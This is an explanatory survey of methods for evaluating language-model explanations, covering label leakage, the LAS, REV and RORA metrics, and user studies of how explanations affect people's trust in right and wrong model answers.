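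The right check depends largely on how difficult the question is for the model. If the model gives the same answer without written steps, the trace is best read as an argument and checked by marking each step for correctness. If the model gets the answer only when it writes out steps, altering an intermediate result, such as the 35 committees, can show whether the answer changes with it.

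## Testing whether the explanation informs its reader

An explanation can be valid, grounded and faithful and still tell its reader nothing new. For the question about what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it, the explanation "A basketball with a hole in it would not be full of air" is correct but only repeats the answer. It lacks what Sun calls *utility*, the quality of helping its user achieve a goal, such as deciding whether to rely on an answer. Testing for utility requires a reader (a person or another model) and a task the explanation might help that reader do better.

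### Rationales that give the answer away

One such task is to predict which answer a model gave. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that a reader can do this, and a good explanation should make the reader's predictions more accurate. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this test to rationales for commonsense questions and SNLI pairs, using T5, a small language model, as the reader.

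A rationale can do well on this test without explaining anything. A reader given the rationale "The answer is full of air" will predict the answer perfectly. This is called *label leakage*, and it can be subtler, as when an explanation that begins "Just because" reveals a neutral label. Hase and colleagues gave T5 the rationale without the question and counted the rationale as leaking if T5 still predicted the answer correctly. By this measure, about 85 percent of the human rationales in CoS-E leak, as do about 97 percent of those in e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues had found the same figure for e-SNLI.

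Some good explanations also count as leaking the answer. "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" explains the answer "full of air", but a reader could probably guess that answer from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues therefore don't treat leakage as a fault in itself and only want to keep it from dominating the score.

Their score, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), takes three steps:

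1. Split the items into those where the rationale alone gives the answer away and those where it doesn't.
2. In each group, calculate the gain, which is the reader's accuracy with the question and rationale minus its accuracy with the question alone.
3. Average the two gains, giving both groups equal weight whatever their size.

Here is an invented example with two systems and 100 questions for each.

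| System and group | Items | Predicted without rationale | Predicted with rationale | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | +40 |
| A, not leaking | 10 | 6 | 3 | −30 |
| B, leaking | 40 | 24 | 36 | +30 |
| B, not leaking | 60 | 36 | 48 | +20 |

System A's LAS is (40 − 30) ÷ 2 = 5, while system B's is (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25. B scores higher even though the reader, given rationales, predicts only 84 of its answers, compared with 93 of A's. Most of A's rationales reveal the answer, and the rest mislead the reader.

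Hase and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. On commonsense questions, T5 predicted 92.3 percent of the answers of a model trained both to answer and to explain its answers, and 90.1 percent of human answers from human rationales. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, while the human rationales scored 14.7, each with a margin of error of about four points.

A weakness of LAS is that a few items can decide half the score when one group is small. If the reader had predicted three more of the ten answers in A's smaller group, A's score would have risen from 5 to 20. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also point out in *RORA* that the score is undefined if every rationale leaks.

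It is also unclear whether T5 can stand in for a person. Three of the researchers took its place for 600 items. Their results matched T5's fairly well on which rationales leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on how much each one helped (0.29). When crowdworkers rated the quality of explanations, their ratings hardly tracked LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the rationale alone gave the answer away. Such ratings are a common measure of plausibility, so high plausibility scores may partly reflect leakage.

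### Measuring what a rationale adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare a rationale with a restatement of the question and answer, much like the earlier test in which raters chose between a dataset's explanation and a plain statement. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to recover the answer from the restatement and another to recover it from the restatement and the rationale together. The score for each item is

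REV = log [p(answer, given restatement and rationale) ÷ p(answer, given restatement)]

The restatement contains the answer, but a model still has to identify which words are the answer. Suppose the model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6. A rationale about cold slowing the growth of mold might raise the probability to 0.9, for a score of log(0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.41. A second copy of the restatement would leave it at 0.6, for a score of zero. A rationale for using a cupboard might lower it to 0.3, for a score of about −0.69.

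Human rationales average 0.79 in ECQA and 0.24 in CoS-E, which fits what people have found by reading them. Those in e-SNLI average only 0.08, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their formulaic wording. That may be part of the reason, but the restatement probably also lowers the score. "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" already shows that the label is entailment, so even an excellent rationale can add almost nothing.

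Jiang and colleagues make the same objection in general terms and show how it applies to StrategyQA's yes/no questions. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the gold rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They used REV and their own score, RORA, to compare rationales like this one with versions that leaked the answer.

| Text scored as the rationale | REV | RORA |
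|---|---|---|
| Gold facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Gold facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV ranks the bare answer first and the gold facts last. RORA instead looks for the leaking words and makes the evaluating model ignore them:

1. A small model predicts the answer from the rationale alone, which reveals the words it relies on.
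2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer.
3. The evaluating model trains on all these versions, so the rewritten words no longer help it.
4. The score is how much the rationale still improves its prediction compared with the question alone.

On rationales from four language models, RORA's scores correlated better than REV's with human judgements of individual rationales (0.36 against 0.05), though 0.36 is still modest. REV did much better on ECQA, where the answers vary from question to question, scoring the gold rationales at 0.28 and the restatements at 0.01.

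Neither score measures whether a rationale is true. A rationale for a wrong answer can also get a high REV score if it supports that answer with new information. Chen and colleagues used REV to score reasoning traces from two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, which answered 77 and 59 percent of commonsense questions correctly. Their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99, so the less accurate model scored slightly higher.

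### Rationales as examples for a model

The intended reader of a rationale can also be a model. In August 2026, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compared the effects of including rationales from people, the tested model itself, or an external model in a prompt. All the rationales argued for the correct answer. Each prompt contained six solved examples chosen from questions the model had previously got wrong. The study tested four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B) on six benchmarks.

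The table shows average accuracy in percent. Only ECQA and e-SNLI have human rationales.

| Benchmark | No rationales | Self-written | Human | By GPT-4o-mini | By o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
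| School mathematics | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

The researchers conclude that rationales often help and that external models are generally the strongest source of them. The averages support this, but the large gains are all in sarcasm and Boolean expressions. On the two benchmarks closest to textual inference, the best rationales raised accuracy by less than one point, and most rationales lowered it. Some of the gains may come from prompting the model to write out its own reasoning. Instructing it to reason step by step, without any examples, gave 75.2 percent accuracy on sarcasm and 80.6 percent on Boolean expressions.

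If a model learns from the content of the rationales, attaching them to the wrong examples should lower its accuracy. The researchers tested this by randomly swapping rationales within each benchmark. Compared with correctly matched rationales, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points for self-written rationales, 5.2 for human ones, 10.2 for those by GPT-4o-mini and 6.4 for those by o3-mini. Rationales from a different benchmark lowered it by 7.5 points. Content therefore matters, but not on every benchmark, since swapping the human rationales lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on e-SNLI and made no real difference on ECQA.

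They also asked whether more faithful self-written rationales were more useful, and measured faithfulness in two ways. For the first metric, they rewrote a rationale to support a different answer and checked whether the model changed its answer to match. The second was the average of three tests, including a similar rewriting test and a check that the model detects when important words are missing from the question. The two metrics disagreed on about half of the rationales. Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted only the top quarter of scores on the averaged metric as faithful. If three-quarters of the rationales counted as faithful under the rewriting metric, for example, the two would have to disagree on at least half.

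Choosing the most faithful rationales raised accuracy by only about one point on average with either metric, while choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points with the averaged metric and 4.1 with the rewriting metric. But mathematics accounts for all of the 4.1-point drop. On the other five benchmarks, the rationales that the rewriting metric ranked lowest raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over a random choice, while those it ranked highest raised it by 1.1. A higher faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee a more useful rationale, at least for a model learning from examples.

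### Predicting answers to related questions

An explanation that describes how a model decides should help people predict the model's answers to other questions. *Counterfactual simulatability* tests this by asking people to predict the model's answer to a related question, so an explanation that only reveals the original answer is less useful. For example, someone who has seen a model's answer and explanation for "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might have to predict its answer for a sports car.

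*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a study with 28 people and questions based on StrategyQA. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its yes/no answer to a related one, before and after reading its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

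Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model's behavior, but the evidence is weak, since people made only about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The increase in their confidence is much clearer and not entirely welcome, although some of it may come from seeing the same question twice.

The participants' comments show when explanations helped and when they misled. One explanation mentioned a program that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant could apply that fact to a question about guaranteed lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would treat police work as dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

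Explanations helped model judges far more than they helped people. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, with almost no difference between reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer. But these gains are a poor guide to what would help a person. On the questions that people also judged, the model judge's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, when random guessing would give about 50. Some of the gain may also have come from judges guessing more often instead of declining to answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations, which is worse than random guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer.

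### Catching wrong answers

Most users care more about whether a model's answer is right than about predicting the model. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found that people checked claims faster with explanations than with Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately, but did worse with a wrong explanation than with none. Its 80 crowdworkers, split into five groups, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Those given ChatGPT's explanations judged 74 percent of the claims correctly and took about one minute per claim. Those given ten Wikipedia passages instead judged 73 percent correctly but took two and a half minutes. Those given neither judged 59 percent correctly.

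In the same study, showing people arguments on both sides reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, but overall they did no better than with passages. A model told to argue against a true claim may also produce nonsense. For example, ChatGPT disputed the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons partly by objecting that Neptune has 14, which supports the claim.

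Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided arguments on readers who had nothing to check an answer against. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table gives percentages for the five groups. The figures for accepted wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

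| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6 | 52 | 56.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0 | 55 | 60.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 47 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces and one-sided arguments each raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only two to five points. These figures don't quite support the researchers' description of both as "persuasive but not informative". The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, and lowest in the group given two-sided arguments, at 40.9 percent. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of a few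 points could easily be chance.

Other research also finds that people trust convincing explanations too much. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. It also cites the term "adversarial helpfulness" for this problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites findings that trust is also affected by tone, length and visual cues, which don't make an argument better.

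### Evidence, prose or both

*Show me the evidence* seems to contradict these findings. Its 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on each claim or do more research, and half the verdicts were wrong. The table compares the two groups that read explanations with a third group that saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
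|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so the study found no sign that prose made people trust wrong verdicts. Whether the verdict was correct had a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.50, where 0.14 is usually considered large).

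The conflict most likely arises because everyone in this study could open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants reported using the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This fits the ChatGPT study, where adding passages to the explanations also reduced reliance on wrong ones. But every group in *Show me the evidence* had the documents, so its results don't measure how much they helped. Participants could also reject a verdict just by asking for more research, which makes caution easier than in a study that requires a true-or-false judgement.

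How a system presents its sources also matters. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* notes that participants in that experiment opened the linked sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In its own study, the documents were in the same window as the claim, and 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim.

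Participants given a prose explanation checked the documents less. In those groups, 55 to 57 percent opened every document, compared with 83 percent in the group without an explanation. The effect was moderate (Cohen's *d* of about 0.6, meaning that the averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart). Less checking may be harmless if the explanation is accurate, but it also means that an inaccurate explanation gets less scrutiny. Some participants also gave more credit to evidence that contained statistics, although they didn't know where the evidence came from.

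Which form is better for judging claims also depends on how often the system is right. In the study with ChatGPT, people judged 87 percent of claims correctly when the explanation was right and 35 percent when it was wrong. With passages, they got 79 and 54 percent of the same claims right. If *a* is the share of explanations that are right, prose gives better results when

0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) > 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*)

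which means that *a* has to be above about 70 percent. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78 percent of the time, so prose came out slightly ahead. The threshold assumes that people would react in the same way to a more or less reliable system.

A prose explanation therefore suits a reader who has little time and a reliable system. A reader who must catch the system's mistakes needs the documents, preferably next to the answer and before the prose. If there are no documents to check, arguments for and against the answer seem the best substitute, though there is little evidence for them. Current models are more accurate than the ones in these studies, which strengthens the case for prose but also gives people less practice at noticing when the prose is wrong.
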